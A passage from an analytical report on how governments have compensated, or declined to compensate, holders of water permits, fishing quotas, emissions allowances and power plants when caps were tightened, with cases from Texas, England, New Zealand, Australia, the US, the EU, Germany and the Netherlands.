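Under the Act, the Authority was expected to close the gap partly by retiring permits, at water users' expense. Aquifer users would pay for the reduction to 450,000 acre-feet, then share the cost of the further cut to 400,000 with holders of river rights downstream. Retiring all 172,000 acre-feet would have cost $344 million at an assumed price of $2,000 an acre-foot, or $860 million at $5,000. In 2007 the legislature instead raised the cap to 572,000 acre-feet and dropped the planned reduction.

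Two later court rulings made cuts to pumping look even more expensive. In *Edwards Aquifer Authority v. Day* (2012), two landowners had asked for 700 acre-feet and received a permit for 14. The Texas Supreme Court held that landowners own the water beneath their land, much as they own oil and gas, and that regulating it too severely can be a taking. It did not decide whether these landowners had suffered one. In *Edwards Aquifer Authority v. Bragg* (2013), an appeals court found that the Authority had taken property from a couple who grew pecans by allowing them about half the water they wanted for one orchard and none for the other. The court based compensation on the fall in the orchards' value, and a jury later awarded about $2.5 million.

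Texas may have raised its cap to avoid paying compensation for enforcing the old one. The rulings cannot have prompted the change, since the first came five years after the legislature acted, but legislators already had reason to expect claims. The 1993 Act declared that the state intended to pay just compensation if carrying it out caused a taking. When the Texas Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1996, it left open whether enforcing the Act would take individual landowners' property.

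The guaranteed minimum was a more direct obstacle. Without it, the Authority could have reached 400,000 acre-feet by cutting every permit by about 30%. The legislature could have repealed the guarantee and let the courts decide whether it owed anything. But a 30% cut would still have been unpopular with a fast-growing city and its neighbouring farmers, even if it cost the treasury nothing. The cost of retiring permits probably helped to raise the cap, but the timing and text of the Act don't show how much of the increase was due to that cost and how much to ordinary resistance to a large cut.

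In the same 2007 law, the legislature still required permit holders to reduce pumping by up to 40%, without compensation, when water levels or spring flows fell far enough. This protects the springs in dry periods and leaves holders with more water in wet years than the old cap would have. It also suggests that legislators were willing to impose losses if they were temporary and followed a published trigger.

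The two court cases are an imperfect guide to what a later cut would cost, because Day and the Braggs complained about how little the Authority initially allowed them to pump, based on their past use. A city that received a full permit and then lost 30% of it would have a different claim, and a weaker one under the *Penn Central* factors. The state treasury would not necessarily pay the compensation. In *Bragg* the court held the Authority responsible, and the Authority raises most of its money from fees on people who pump, so other users bear much of the cost.

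### Paying for dry years

The Authority found a cheaper way to get more water to the springs in a drought. Under its habitat plan, irrigators could sign up for five years and receive $50 an acre-foot each year, plus $150 in any year when low water levels required them to stop pumping. If they had to stop in one of the five years, an acre-foot would cost $400 over the contract. Irrigators keep their permits, and the Authority doesn't have to permanently buy water it needs only in some years.

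The US government has made larger temporary payments on the Colorado River, where, as in Texas, users hold rights to fixed quantities that add up to more than the supply. In 2022 it offered users in the lower basin $330 an acre-foot to leave water in the system for one year, $365 a year for two years and $400 a year for three. A user who accepted the three-year offer would receive a total of $1,200 for each acre-foot and keep the right. These agreements run only to the end of 2026, when the river's 2007 operating rules also expire, and the next set of rules will still have to deal with the excess rights.

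### England gives notice

In England, anyone who takes more than a small amount of water from a river or aquifer generally needs an abstraction licence for a fixed quantity. Existing users received permanent licences by right when the system began in the 1960s, but newer licences have time limits. The Environment Agency can cut or revoke a permanent licence, but traditionally it had to compensate the holder for the loss. It raised the money through a charge on licence holders, similar to the compulsory fund that Span suggested.

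Parliament has withdrawn that protection in stages. Under the Water Act 2003, holders of permanent licences lost the right to compensation from July 2012 if their abstraction was causing serious environmental damage. In 2014 Parliament ended compensation for water companies. Under the Environment Act 2021, the Agency will be able to change or revoke a permanent licence without compensation from 1 January 2028 if this is necessary to protect the environment, even if the damage is not serious. It will also be able to remove volume that a holder has left unused for many years.

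The Act became law in November 2021, giving holders just over six years' notice. The value of that notice depends on what they own. At a discount rate of 5%, six years of income is worth only about a quarter of the value of a permanent licence. But a farmer whose pumps were due for replacement in 2027 can use them for their full life before deciding whether to replace them. A farmer who had just built a £500,000 reservoir to last 25 years would still have about £380,000 to write off at the end of the notice period, assuming the reservoir lost value evenly.

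Farmers' organisations, including the National Farmers' Union, objected to losing compensation. They argued that growers had borrowed and invested on the understanding that their licences were permanent, and that irrigated land is worth less without secure water. They also objected to the rule on unused volume, because a potato grower may need the full amount only in a drought and would run short then if the volume he left unused in other years had been taken away.

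The objection about investment is strongest for assets that predate 2021 and will outlast 2027. Anyone who builds after the warning can take the risk into account, as Kaplow would want. The objection about unused water is harder to dismiss, because the rule gives a careful grower a reason to pump more than he needs in wet years to keep his licence intact. The long notice period also gives the Agency a financial reason to delay cuts on a damaged river until 2028, since it may have to compensate for a cut that takes effect in December 2027 but not for the same cut a month later.

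Holders may still have a claim under human rights law after 2028. Mr Mott won his case even though the statute let the Agency limit his catch without compensation. But he had less than two months' warning, and a farmer with six years to prepare would find it harder to show that a cut placed an excessive burden on him, unless he lost nearly all his water and his neighbours kept theirs.

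## How have cuts to fishing quotas been paid for?

Texas raised its water cap rather than pay to retire the permits that exceeded it. New Zealand faced a similar bill for cutting fishing quotas in 1989. The government had issued quotas as fixed tonnages and promised to pay holders for later cuts. It then discovered that one of its most valuable stocks could support far less fishing than it had allowed, so it changed the quotas to shares of the total allowed catch, which made holders bear the loss. It also owed some fishers for an earlier cut, and in 1990 Parliament passed that debt to other fishers, who are still paying it.

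### Paying for the first cut

By the early 1980s boats had badly overfished New Zealand's inshore waters, partly because the government had encouraged the industry to grow since the early 1960s. *Fishing Quota Markets* (Newell, Sanchirico and Kerr, 2002) reports that the snapper catch peaked in 1978 and was 43% lower by 1983. In 1986 the government capped the catch of the main species and divided each cap into tradeable quotas.

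Fishers received quota based on their best two years between 1982 and 1984. Officials could increase the amount for anyone who depended heavily on a fishery, and many others won increases on appeal. The provisional quotas therefore often added up to more than the catch limit, even before the government allowed for past overfishing.

The government decided that fishers deserved compensation, though it could have scaled every quota down without paying, which is broadly what it does now when it adds a species to the system. In *Te Ohu Kai Moana Trustee Ltd v The Attorney-General*, a High Court judgment on a later dispute, Boldt (2025) calls the decision to compensate "fateful" and says it was rather short-sighted of the fishers to assume they could go on catching as much as before. Their assumption looks more reasonable given the state's own efforts to bring more boats into the fishery.

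Fishers could choose between two kinds of compensation, the first of which was cash. A former fisheries official told the court that the government paid about NZ$42 million for some 16,000 tonnes in two rounds of buybacks, or roughly NZ$2,600 a tonne. Newell and his colleagues put the figures at NZ$45 million for 15,000 tonnes, or NZ$3,000 a tonne.

The second was a promise of quota later, under section 28N of the Fisheries Act 1983. A fisher who gave up ten tonnes received a "28N right" to ten tonnes, which the government would turn into quota for free when the catch limit rose. Fishers cannot sell these rights and lose them if they stop holding quota in the fishery, according to option4.

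A fisher who took the promise was relying on the stock to recover enough for the catch limit to rise. If the limit never rises, the promise is worth nothing, and even if it does, quota that arrives after 20 years is worth about 38% of the same quota today at a discount rate of 5%. The promise saved the government cash in 1986 but left it with an obligation that had no end date, while the buyback cost more at first but left nothing owing.

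### From tonnes to shares

Under the 1986 rules, if a catch limit later fell, the government would usually reduce each holder's quota and pay market value for the amount cut. If the limit rose, the government could sell the additional quota. The government therefore took both the gains and the losses. This meets Kaplow's demand that the two be treated alike, although he would have left both with the investor.

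Orange roughy made this arrangement unaffordable. Fishers discovered large numbers of this deep-water fish off New Zealand in the late 1970s, and its catch limit peaked at 63,110 tonnes in 1988. Research then showed that the limit was far too high, because orange roughy live much longer and breed more slowly than other fish. Newell and his colleagues estimate that orange roughy live more than 125 years on average.

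Buying back half of the 1988 limit at NZ$3,000 a tonne, the price paid for inshore fish, would have cost about NZ$95 million. The former official thought the cuts could have cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars, and said ministers did not want to pay. Newell and his colleagues cite an estimate of NZ$100 million for further reductions in catch limits. These estimates are uncertain, but even the lowest is more than twice the cost of the 1986 buybacks.

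In September 1989 the fisheries ministry and two industry bodies agreed to a new system, which Parliament enacted in 1990. Each holder's tonnage would rise and fall in proportion to the catch limit. The government would no longer pay for cuts, and holders would receive increases free. Newell and his colleagues write that the industry received compensation for cuts during a transition that lasted until 1994. A law passed in 1996 divided every fishery into 100 million shares and gave holders a separate annual right to catch fish in proportion to their shares.

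Free increases were worth most to holders of quota for stocks that could recover quickly. Orange roughy quota holders got much less from the exchange. A tonne that returns after 30 years is worth only about 23% of a tonne today at the same discount rate, and orange roughy breed so slowly that they may need longer to recover. Quota holders for some inshore stocks faced a different problem, because other fishers' 28N rights gave them first claim on any recovery.

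A High Court judge, McGechan, wrote in 1997 that the government's shortage of money had probably influenced the change, but he also saw an economic argument for it, which was that an industry should take more care of a fish stock if it bears the risk of the stock shrinking. There is some evidence that it did. Quota owners formed companies that paid for research and helped government scientists assess stocks, and one scientist told Newell and his colleagues that relations with the industry had improved. But owners of secure fixed tonnages might also have paid for research, so this does not show that the transfer of risk caused these changes.

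Newell and his colleagues found that quota prices also rose between 1986 and 2000, after allowing for fish prices, costs and other influences. Quota prices rose most for stocks whose catch limits had fallen furthest below past catches. This suggests that lower limits made fishing more profitable, though not necessarily that each holding became more valuable.

### A debt passed to other fishers

Under the original rules, 28N rights did little harm to other quota holders. When a catch limit rose, the government gave new quota to the people it owed instead of selling it, so other holders lost only the chance to buy some.

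After 1990 the government had no new quota to give. Parliament kept its promise to the 28N holders by giving them first claim on any increase in the catch limit, which would reduce everyone else's share. The table compares the rules.

| Change in the catch limit | 1986 rules | 1990 rules, no 28N rights | 1990 rules, 28N rights outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| It falls | The state pays holders | All holders lose in proportion | All holders lose in proportion |
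| It rises | The state gives 28N holders new quota, then can sell the rest | All holders gain in proportion | 28N holders take the increase until the debt is paid |

The 2025 judgment gives an example of how much this can matter. Ten holders each own 10% of a fishery with a 100-tonne limit, and another company has 28N rights to 60 tonnes. The limit falls to 20 tonnes because the stock is in trouble, then recovers in stages.

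| Catch limit (tonnes) | Ten original holders together | Company with 28N rights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 100 | 25 | 75 |

The fishery ends with the same catch limit it started with, but the original holders have lost three quarters of their shares. The company has received more than the 60 tonnes it was owed, because its new shares entitle it to part of the last increase. If the limit had risen straight from 100 tonnes to 160, the company would have received its 60 tonnes and the others could still have caught 100.

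The effect on any holder therefore depends on the order and size of changes in the limit, which are unrelated to how much the government owed in 1986. Nobody loses anything if the limit stays constant, but the original holders may lose everything if it falls to zero and then recovers. In 2023 the fisheries minister reduced one scallop limit to zero, although nobody held 28N rights in that fishery.

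The rule also undermines the economic argument for the 1990 reform, which was that fishers would look after stocks because they would lose from a decline and gain from a recovery. Where large 28N rights remain, ordinary holders share the losses from a decline, but the gains from a recovery go to the holders of 28N rights. The best outcome ordinary holders can hope for is therefore a catch limit that never changes, while a company with 28N rights can profit if a stock collapses and then recovers.

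Few holders noticed at first that they had lost shares. The industry learned from the 1989 agreement only that people who had taken uncompensated cuts would have first preference when limits rose, which was already the case. Officials did not publicise the transfers, and a holder whose permitted catch changed each year could easily mistake a lost share for a normal adjustment. The system of 100 million shares made the losses visible when it took effect in 2001.

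### The Māori settlement

The dispute reached court because some of the lost quota had come from a settlement between the government and Māori. The 1840 Treaty of Waitangi had guaranteed Māori possession of their fisheries. In 1989 Parliament agreed to transfer 10% of existing quota to them. A final settlement in 1992 added NZ$150 million and a promise of 20% of the quota for any new species. In return, Māori gave up their right to bring claims over commercial fishing. The money was partly for buying half of Sealord, which held 26% of the country's quota.

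In September 2004 a law came into force that listed the settlement shares and distributed them among Māori groups. Six days later, increases in catch limits transferred shares in seven stocks to holders of 28N rights. The shares listed in the law no longer matched the shares available, so Parliament had to amend the law.

In 2019 a working group of officials, industry representatives and Te Ohu Kaimoana (the trust that represents Māori fishing interests) recommended that the government pay 28N holders to give up their rights. The next year the industry and the trust proposed also compensating Māori for quota already lost. The fisheries minister said he preferred to let the courts decide. He had little financial reason to hurry, since other fishers, not the government, bore the cost of every further transfer.

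Te Ohu Kaimoana sued in 2023. In 2024 it asked for temporary protection before a possible increase in the catch limit for one snapper fishery. The Spinoff's *The Crown has been siphoning off Māori fisheries quota for decades* reports an estimate that NZ$10 million of quota was at risk in that fishery.

The government argued that Māori had accepted quota on the same terms as everyone else. The rule giving 28N holders priority already existed in 1992, and the settlement agreement did not exempt Māori from it. Māori negotiators had proposed clauses to protect the value of their quota, but the final agreement omitted them. The government also relied on *Snapper1 Appeal Court decision* (Tipping, 1997), a ruling on a cut to the snapper catch limit. The Court of Appeal had accepted that quota was valuable property, but held that the law creating it also allowed the government to reduce it, and that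 Māori holders had no greater protection than others.

Boldt nevertheless ruled for Te Ohu Kaimoana in March 2025. The judge found that neither side had considered 28N rights during the 1992 negotiations and both had intended the transfer of quota to be permanent. A settlement does not need a clause to stop one side from taking back what it gave. The judge distinguished these losses from ordinary cuts, which every holder shares and may recover when the limit rises.

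The ruling requires the government to make up for the loss of settlement quota, but leaves the form and amount of redress to negotiation. In April 2025, RNZ (2025) reported a claim that Māori were owed a "substantial" sum. The ruling let the transfers stand because Parliament had authorised them. Holders of 28N rights can still claim what the government promised them in 1986.

Other quota holders gained nothing from the judgment. They had lost shares under the same rule, but they had no agreement with the government beyond the fisheries law. Similarly, holders in the American fishing permit cases had only the rights the statute gave them. Māori succeeded because the government had made them a separate promise in exchange for something they could not get back.

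In March 2026, the government introduced a bill to reform the Fisheries Act, according to MPI's *Fisheries reform*. The industry body Seafood New Zealand says the government later decided not to proceed with the bill during the current parliamentary term.

### Lending the money for a buyback

New Zealand made other fishers pay the government's debt without asking them. The United States has charged fishers openly, by lending the money for buybacks and recovering it through a fee on the fish that the remaining boats land. Those who stay may benefit from having fewer competitors, so it can be fair to ask them to contribute.

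Suppose a fishery lands $100 million of fish a year and the government lends $30 million to buy out some of its boats. If the remaining fleet keeps landings at $100 million, a 5% fee on landings raises $5 million a year and repays the loan in a little over seven years at 5% interest. If landings fall to $50 million, the fee raises $2.5 million a year and repayment takes about 19 years. If landings fall below $30 million, the fee does not cover the interest.

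The risk is greatest in the fisheries that most need a cut, since a depleted stock means lower landings for years. A lender who expected this might reduce the loan, charge a higher fee or ask taxpayers to pay part of the cost. The fleet can also regain its old capacity while still repaying the loan, if sellers use the money to enter the same fishery with other boats or the remaining owners install larger engines and nets. A firm limit on the total catch prevents the fleet from taking more fish, but it does not prevent owners from wasting money on extra capacity.

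### Negotiating with small fisheries

New Zealand's promise to pay market value was at least workable, because many people traded quota. By 2000 they had made about 23,000 sales and 140,000 leases. The typical market had 47 owners, though some had far fewer, and the smallest had only one. Most of Western Australia's recent compensation schemes have involved small fisheries with few sales to use as a guide to market value.

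*Review of approaches for determining commercial fisheries compensation* (Vieira, McLeod and colleagues, 2024), written for Australia's Fisheries Research and Development Corporation, examined five of these schemes. The schemes arose from competing uses of the sea as well as concerns about fish. The affected areas included abalone habitat near a marina, prawn grounds near a gas project and a new marine park. Most were voluntary. The government completed all five, but with considerable difficulty.

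Fishers told the researchers that the first offers were far lower than they had expected and that officials did not explain the calculations. Some suspected that the government had deliberately started low. This is hard to establish from interviews, because sellers have reason to think any offer too low and a government with limited funds has reason to start cautiously. The lack of explanation is a clearer failure, because a fisher who does not know whether an offer reflects his catch, his profits or the price of his licence cannot tell which figures to dispute.

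Many of the negotiations took two years or more, and some began late, often only after the industry had lobbied politicians. Vieira and his colleagues report that the uncertainty distressed fishers. The uncertainty can also reduce the value of a fishing business, because a fisher who expects to leave soon has little reason to replace an engine. If the talks fail, he still has his licence, but his boat is in worse condition.

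The disputes were harder to resolve because few licences changed hands and the state's fisheries department did not keep records of the prices. Officials could try to estimate a licence's value from fishing income instead, but they lacked detailed accounts for many businesses. Estimates based on the value of the catch depended on dockside prices, which could be inaccurate. The committees that advised the minister on claims had no written guidance, and fishers thought some outside valuers knew little about the industry.

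The law on marine reserves created a further difficulty by basing compensation on the fall in a licence's market value, which reflects the loss to the average licence holder rather than to the people who fished in the reserve. If a new reserve closed the grounds nearest to one fisher's harbour, he might lose half of his income, but the price of a licence might fall by only 5% because most buyers would fish elsewhere.

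Vieira and his colleagues recommend compulsory schemes for most foreseeable cases. Some of the voluntary schemes already looked more like compulsory acquisition. If compulsion were open, fishers would at least know that they were negotiating over the amount rather than over whether to leave. It would also prevent one owner from holding out for an excessive price when the government needs every licence. The proposal depends on safeguards, including a published timetable and formula, independent valuers and a right of appeal. Without them, fishers would lose the one real advantage they have in a voluntary scheme, the ability to refuse a bad offer.

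They also suggest that governments should sometimes use a generous formula instead of spending heavily on precise valuations. If officials and ten licence holders disagree by $10,000 each, a $150,000 study costs more than conceding the full $100,000. Michelman's concern for settlement costs leads to the same conclusion. The advice suits the small fisheries in the review, but not a large one. Overpaying by NZ$500 a tonne for 16,000 tonnes would have added NZ$8 million to New Zealand's buyback.

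## What happened when emissions allowances and power plants lost value?

When New Zealand first cut its fishers' catch, it gave them cash or a promise of later quota. American power companies received neither when their sulphur dioxide allowances lost almost all their value between 2005 and 2012. The European Union has since found a way to shrink a pollution market without taking allowances from the companies that hold them. Power station owners have been compensated for closures in some cases but not in others. The German company RWE, for example, obtained €2.6 billion for closing lignite plants in Germany but nothing for giving up coal in the Netherlands.

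### America's sulphur allowances

In 1995 the US government began giving power plants free allowances, each permitting the emission of one ton of sulphur dioxide, a main cause of acid rain. From 2000 it capped emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level, and companies could sell spare allowances or bank them for later. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) judges the first decade a success. Emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, and prices were remarkably stable.

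Researchers found that fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide did far more harm to people than acid rain did to forests and lakes. Later estimates put the programme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and its costs at no more than $2 billion, which suggested that deeper cuts were worth making. But the law gave the Environmental Protection Agency no power to lower the cap. A bill to lower it failed in 2005, and the agency tried to get the same result through another part of the Clean Air Act. Its new rule would make plants in many eastern states surrender three allowances instead of one for every ton they emitted, so each allowance would cover only a third of a ton there.

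Allowance holders gained at first. They could bank old allowances for use under the new rule, so demand and prices rose.

| When | Price of an allowance |
|---|---|
| 2004 auction | $273 |
| 2005 auction | $703 |
| Peak, 2005 | over $1,200 |
| 11 July 2008, before the court ruling | $315 |
| 11 July 2008, after the ruling | $115 |
| 2009 auction | $70 |
| 2012 auction | $0.56 |

The expected cut explains only part of the peak. Hurricanes had disrupted gas supplies, and broken railway tracks had delayed deliveries of low-sulphur coal. Much of the later fall came before the ruling, as gas supplies recovered and the agency said it would reconsider its rule.

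North Carolina and other states had sued in 2006. The Clean Air Act requires each state to keep its pollution from spoiling the air in others, and they argued that unlimited trading across state lines was inconsistent with this duty because a plant could buy allowances instead of cutting the pollution that blew into other states. In July 2008 a federal appeals court struck down the rule, but it later let the rule stay in force while the agency wrote a replacement. The replacement came in 2011, set a limit for each state and allowed little trading between them. A plant in a state with a tight limit then had to cut its emissions no matter how many old allowances it owned.

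Holders therefore lost nearly all the value of their allowances even as pollution limits became stricter. In the earlier examples, a lower cap raised the price of an entitlement because users still needed one for every unit of use. Here the new state limits replaced the old allowances as the effective restriction on pollution. By 2010 power plants emitted only 5.1 million tons, far below the federal cap. At auction prices, 10,000 banked allowances were worth about $7 million in 2005 and $5,600 in 2012. Their owner had no claim to compensation because allowances are not property under the Clean Air Act.

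The market collapsed along with the price. Schmalensee and Stavins add that the programme's success may have contributed, because plants' costs of cutting emissions had become more alike, so they had less to gain from trading. They also warn that investors may now trust other pollution markets less. Companies that cleaned up early have the most reason for distrust, since they had the most allowances to bank. A firm that installed a scrubber in 2005 and planned to sell 10,000 spare allowances a year would have expected to earn $7 million a year from them, but that income soon disappeared.

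If regulators had been able to lower the federal cap, both the public and these firms would probably have been better off. Every plant would still have needed allowances, and firms that had saved them would have gained from the shortage.

### How Europe cancels allowances

The European Union's carbon market also had too many allowances. Since 2019 the EU has reduced the surplus through its Market Stability Reserve, which removes allowances from future auctions but doesn't take any that companies already hold. Each year the European Commission counts the allowances in circulation. If there are between 833 million and 1,096 million, it withholds the excess over 833 million from auctions during the following 12 months. If there are more than 1,096 million, it withholds 24% of the total. If there are fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million from the reserve.

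Semenova's *190 million ETS allowances will be transferred to the market reserve* reports a count of 1,023,494,202 for 2025. Subtracting 833 million leaves 190,494,202, the same number that H2 Bulletin's *EU to Remove 190 Million Carbon Allowances from Market* gives for withdrawals between September 2026 and August 2027.

At first the reserve only stored allowances. Since 2023 the EU has cancelled all those held above a threshold. This threshold was initially the previous year's auction volume and has been 400 million since 2024. The European Commission puts the total cancelled so far at 3.2 billion, about three times as many as the EU sold and gave away in 2025.

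No company lost an allowance it owned. Governments gave up the chance to sell these allowances, and companies that need to buy at auction pay more for the rest. Existing holders benefit as they would if the state had bought units from others, but the state did not have to buy anything. At the average 2025 auction price of about €73, buying 3.2 billion allowances would have cost roughly €234 billion. Governments have forgone far less than that, because selling so many would have driven the price down.

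This method works only if the regulator still has entitlements to withhold. The EU auctions more than half of its allowances each year. New Zealand had already permanently given away its fishing quotas, so it could not have cut the orange roughy catch by cancelling a future sale.

In April 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop cancelling extra allowances and keep them as a buffer against shortages (*EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market*, 2026). The change would apply only once it became law, so earlier adoption would save more allowances (European Parliament, *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*). BILL's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, an entry in an automated tracker that warns of possible errors, listed a provisional agreement in November 2026 that Parliament and the Council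 had yet to adopt.

Ending the cancellations could cost holders money even though it takes no allowances from them. Allowances that are stored instead of cancelled may return to the market when prices are high. A company that bought allowances in 2025 because it expected permanent cancellation would then own allowances that are less scarce than it had expected. The same change would help a factory that still has to buy allowances.

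### Free allowances as payment in advance

A government can also compensate an industry by giving it free allowances when it introduces the cap. In *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods Under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program*, Hafstead, Goulder and Dworsky (2010) modelled an American cap on greenhouse gases and found that giving away fewer than 15% of the allowances was generally enough to prevent losses of profit.

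That is enough, even though firms need an allowance for every ton they emit, because their customers pay for most of the allowances through higher prices. Suppose an industry emits 100 million tons a year, the cap is 80 million, and an allowance costs $20. The industry spends $200 million on reducing emissions and needs allowances worth $1.6 billion, so its costs rise by $1.8 billion. If it recovers $1.6 billion through higher prices, its profit falls by $200 million.

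| Share of allowances given free | Value of free allowances | Change in annual profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | −$200 million |
| 12.5% | $200 million | $0 |
| 50% | $800 million | +$600 million |
| 100% | $1.6 billion | +$1.4 billion |

Electricity prices rise even if generators receive every allowance for free. If an allowance sells for $20, a generator that uses one gives up $20 in revenue, so it will not produce electricity unless the price covers that amount. With full free allocation, customers in effect pay the industry for allowances the state gave it for free.

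The right share of free allowances depends on how much of the cost firms can pass on. If the same industry could recover only half of the $1.8 billion, it would lose $900 million and need 56% of the allowances free. A steelmaker whose foreign rivals pay no carbon price may be in this position. Firms within an industry can also differ widely from the average. An owner of nuclear plants gains from a higher electricity price and has few emissions to pay for, while an owner of old coal plants may lose heavily.

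Congress gave power companies nearly all their sulphur allowances free, but had less reason to fear overpaying them. In 1990 American regulators set electricity prices according to companies' costs. Schmalensee and Stavins explain that lawmakers therefore expected customers to receive the benefit of free allowances. Free allocation also won votes for the programme, because Congress could favour particular regions without raising total emissions.

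Any overpayment at the start weakens the case for paying again when the cap falls. In the example, an industry that gets all its allowances free is $1.4 billion a year better off than before the cap, so a later cut would leave it worse off than with no cap only if the cut reduced its annual profit by more than that amount. As with fishing quotas, this argument does not apply to someone who bought allowances from the first recipient at full price.

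### Closing German power stations

Germany has had to work out what it owes for power stations, which are much harder to repurpose than allowances are to sell. A 2002 law, based on a deal with the owners, let each nuclear reactor generate a fixed further amount of electricity before closing. In late 2010 parliament raised those amounts, extending the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it withdrew the increase and set final closing dates, the last in 2022.

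The owners sued, and in December 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the new law. The judges held that the state had not expropriated the companies and did not have to pay for the extra electricity granted in 2010, which the companies had done nothing to earn. They required a remedy for two smaller losses. The first was the part of their 2002 amounts that RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall, unlike their competitors, could not use before the closing dates. The second was any money owners had spent on their reactors between late 2010 and March 2011 because parliament had just extended the reactors' lives.

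The ruling treats a gift differently from money spent in reliance on the state, much as Michelman's reasoning about fairness would. It also gives official encouragement more weight than the American courts did in the case of the *Atlantic Star*, whose owner had bought the ship while officials were asking for larger vessels.

In 2020 the court rejected Parliament's first remedy and required it to revise the law. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion, including €1.43 billion for Vattenfall and €880 million for RWE.

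Germany passed a law to phase out coal in 2020 and chose how to compensate plant owners based on how many there were. Two companies, RWE and LEAG, ran most of the plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal, so an auction would have had little competition. The government instead negotiated payments of €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG. In 2022 RWE agreed to stop burning lignite by 2030, eight years earlier than planned, for no additional money. This suggests that RWE no longer expected to earn much from lignite in those last years, although the government offered it other concessions.

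The regulator held reverse auctions for hard-coal plants, which had more owners. In the first, in 2020, it would pay up to €165,000 per megawatt of capacity. The successful bidders accepted about €317 million for 4,800 megawatts, an average of €66,000 per megawatt, or 40% of the maximum. The maximum fell in later rounds, and the law let the regulator eventually close plants without payment, so an owner who waited for a better price risked getting nothing.

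Vattenfall bid successfully to close its Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which it had opened in 2015 at a cost of about €3 billion. The plant had a capacity of roughly 1,600 megawatts, so it could have earned at most €264 million in the auction, less than a tenth of what it cost. Vattenfall's bid reflected what it still expected to earn by keeping the plant open, which was evidently far less than it had spent. A scheme that repaid construction costs would have given Vattenfall many times more than it was willing to accept.

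### The Dutch coal ban

Two German companies opened coal plants in the Netherlands, RWE at Eemshaven in 2015 and Uniper near Rotterdam a year later. Both expected to burn coal for around 40 years. In 2019 the Dutch parliament voted to end the use of coal in electricity generation by 2030 at the latest, and offered the two companies no money. RWE claimed €1.4 billion in compensation. DutchNews.nl (2022) puts Uniper's claim at €1 billion, but BNN Bloomberg (2022) reports that Uniper never disclosed a figure.

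The District Court of The Hague rejected both claims on 30 November 2022, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *RWE and Uniper v. the Netherlands (Ministry of Climate and Energy)*. It accepted that the ban interfered with the companies' property but found the interference proportionate. GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE Uniper damages for coal phase out* (2022) explains that the judges treated the ban as regulation, not expropriation, because Uniper could still use its site after the phase-out and already planned a coal-free business there. A finding of expropriation would have guaranteed compensation. The court also considered that the owners could keep earning money and limit their losses during the transition, according to *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper* by SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns against such claims.

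The long transition was valuable, though worth less than the lost years. At a discount rate of 5%, ten years of steady income are worth about 47% as much as 35 years of it. But future earnings were uncertain, and the government argued that the plants were already losing money. If so, the companies had made a bad investment before the ban, and compensating them for 35 years of profit would have paid them for earnings they were unlikely to receive.

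The court also held, less convincingly, that the owners could have foreseen a ban. European governments had promised for years to cut carbon emissions, but those promises gave investors less information than a date for a ban would have, and the Dutch state had let both companies open new coal plants shortly before it banned coal.

Vattenfall's older Hemweg plant in Amsterdam had to stop burning coal almost immediately under the same law, and the state paid €52.5 million for it. The state refused to compensate the owners who had ten years to adjust. Mr Mott's situation was more like Hemweg's, because he lost nearly all of his salmon catch after less than two months' warning.

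RWE and Uniper had also brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign energy investors take a state before private arbitrators. Such claims can bypass national courts and their rules on property. Vattenfall had used the treaty to demand €4.7 billion from Germany for its reactors, and dropped the demand as part of the 2021 settlement.

The Dutch claims ended without any payment to the companies. Uniper agreed to withdraw its claim when the German government rescued it during the 2022 gas crisis. In 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that RWE's claim was inadmissible under EU law, as SOMO's *RWE’s arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible* reports. The European Court of Justice had earlier ruled against arbitration between an EU state and an investor from another EU country. The German decision did not bind the arbitrators, but RWE later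 dropped the case. By then the two claims had cost Dutch taxpayers €5.4 million in arbitration expenses. An investor from outside the EU would not face the EU-law obstacle, so the treaty could still favor a foreign owner over a domestic one, even if their plants closed on the same day.

### Did investors expect payment?

Kaplow warned that investors would learn to count on compensation if governments usually paid it. In *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations*, Sen and von Schickfus (2019) tested whether investors expected compensation, using two changes in 2015 to a German plan for lignite plants.

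In March of that year the economy ministry proposed charging plants more than 20 years old for emissions above a set amount. The authors calculated that this would have reduced RWE's profits by about 18%. After the industry and trade unions protested, the government decided in July to move 2.7 gigawatts of lignite capacity into a reserve before closing it permanently, and to pay the owners €1.61 billion. Lawyers for the German parliament then said the payment might break EU rules on state aid, and in September the European Commission said it was considering an investigation.

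Sen and von Schickfus compared how each company's shares moved over the five days around each announcement with how they would normally have moved, given the German stock market's movement. They estimated the normal relationship from the 90 trading days before those five days. Each row of the table shows the average difference for several announcements.

| News | RWE | E.ON |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on old plants, no compensation | +1.2% | +1.1% |
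| Paid reserve instead | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| Payment may be illegal | −10.2% | −7.2% |

Only the falls in the last row are statistically significant. Shareholders did not react to the charge or to the offer of payment, but they sold when the payment was in doubt. The paper concludes that shareholders had expected compensation from the start. It rules out that everyone already knew about the charge, because trading in German electricity futures jumped the day the news broke.

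Shareholders might also have ignored the charge because they thought it would never become law. The minister had not even told his coalition partners about it. That would explain the calm in March, but not the fall in September.

The September falls may partly reflect other news. A few days before the Commission's statement, the press reported a study showing that power companies had set aside too little money to dismantle their reactors. To allow for this, the paper compares RWE and E.ON with EnBW, which had nuclear plants but no lignite plants old enough for the charge, and still finds large falls. But two public bodies owned nearly all of EnBW's shares, so its price may have been slow to respond to news. The size of E.ON's fall is also hard to explain. Its shares fell by 22% around the September statement and RWE's by 15%, yet old lignite plants made up 8% of E.ON's capacity and 31% of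 RWE's, and E.ON had no plants in the proposed reserve. Part of RWE's fall in August came from disappointing earnings. The paper is good evidence that shareholders cared about compensation, but the size of the effect is doubtful.

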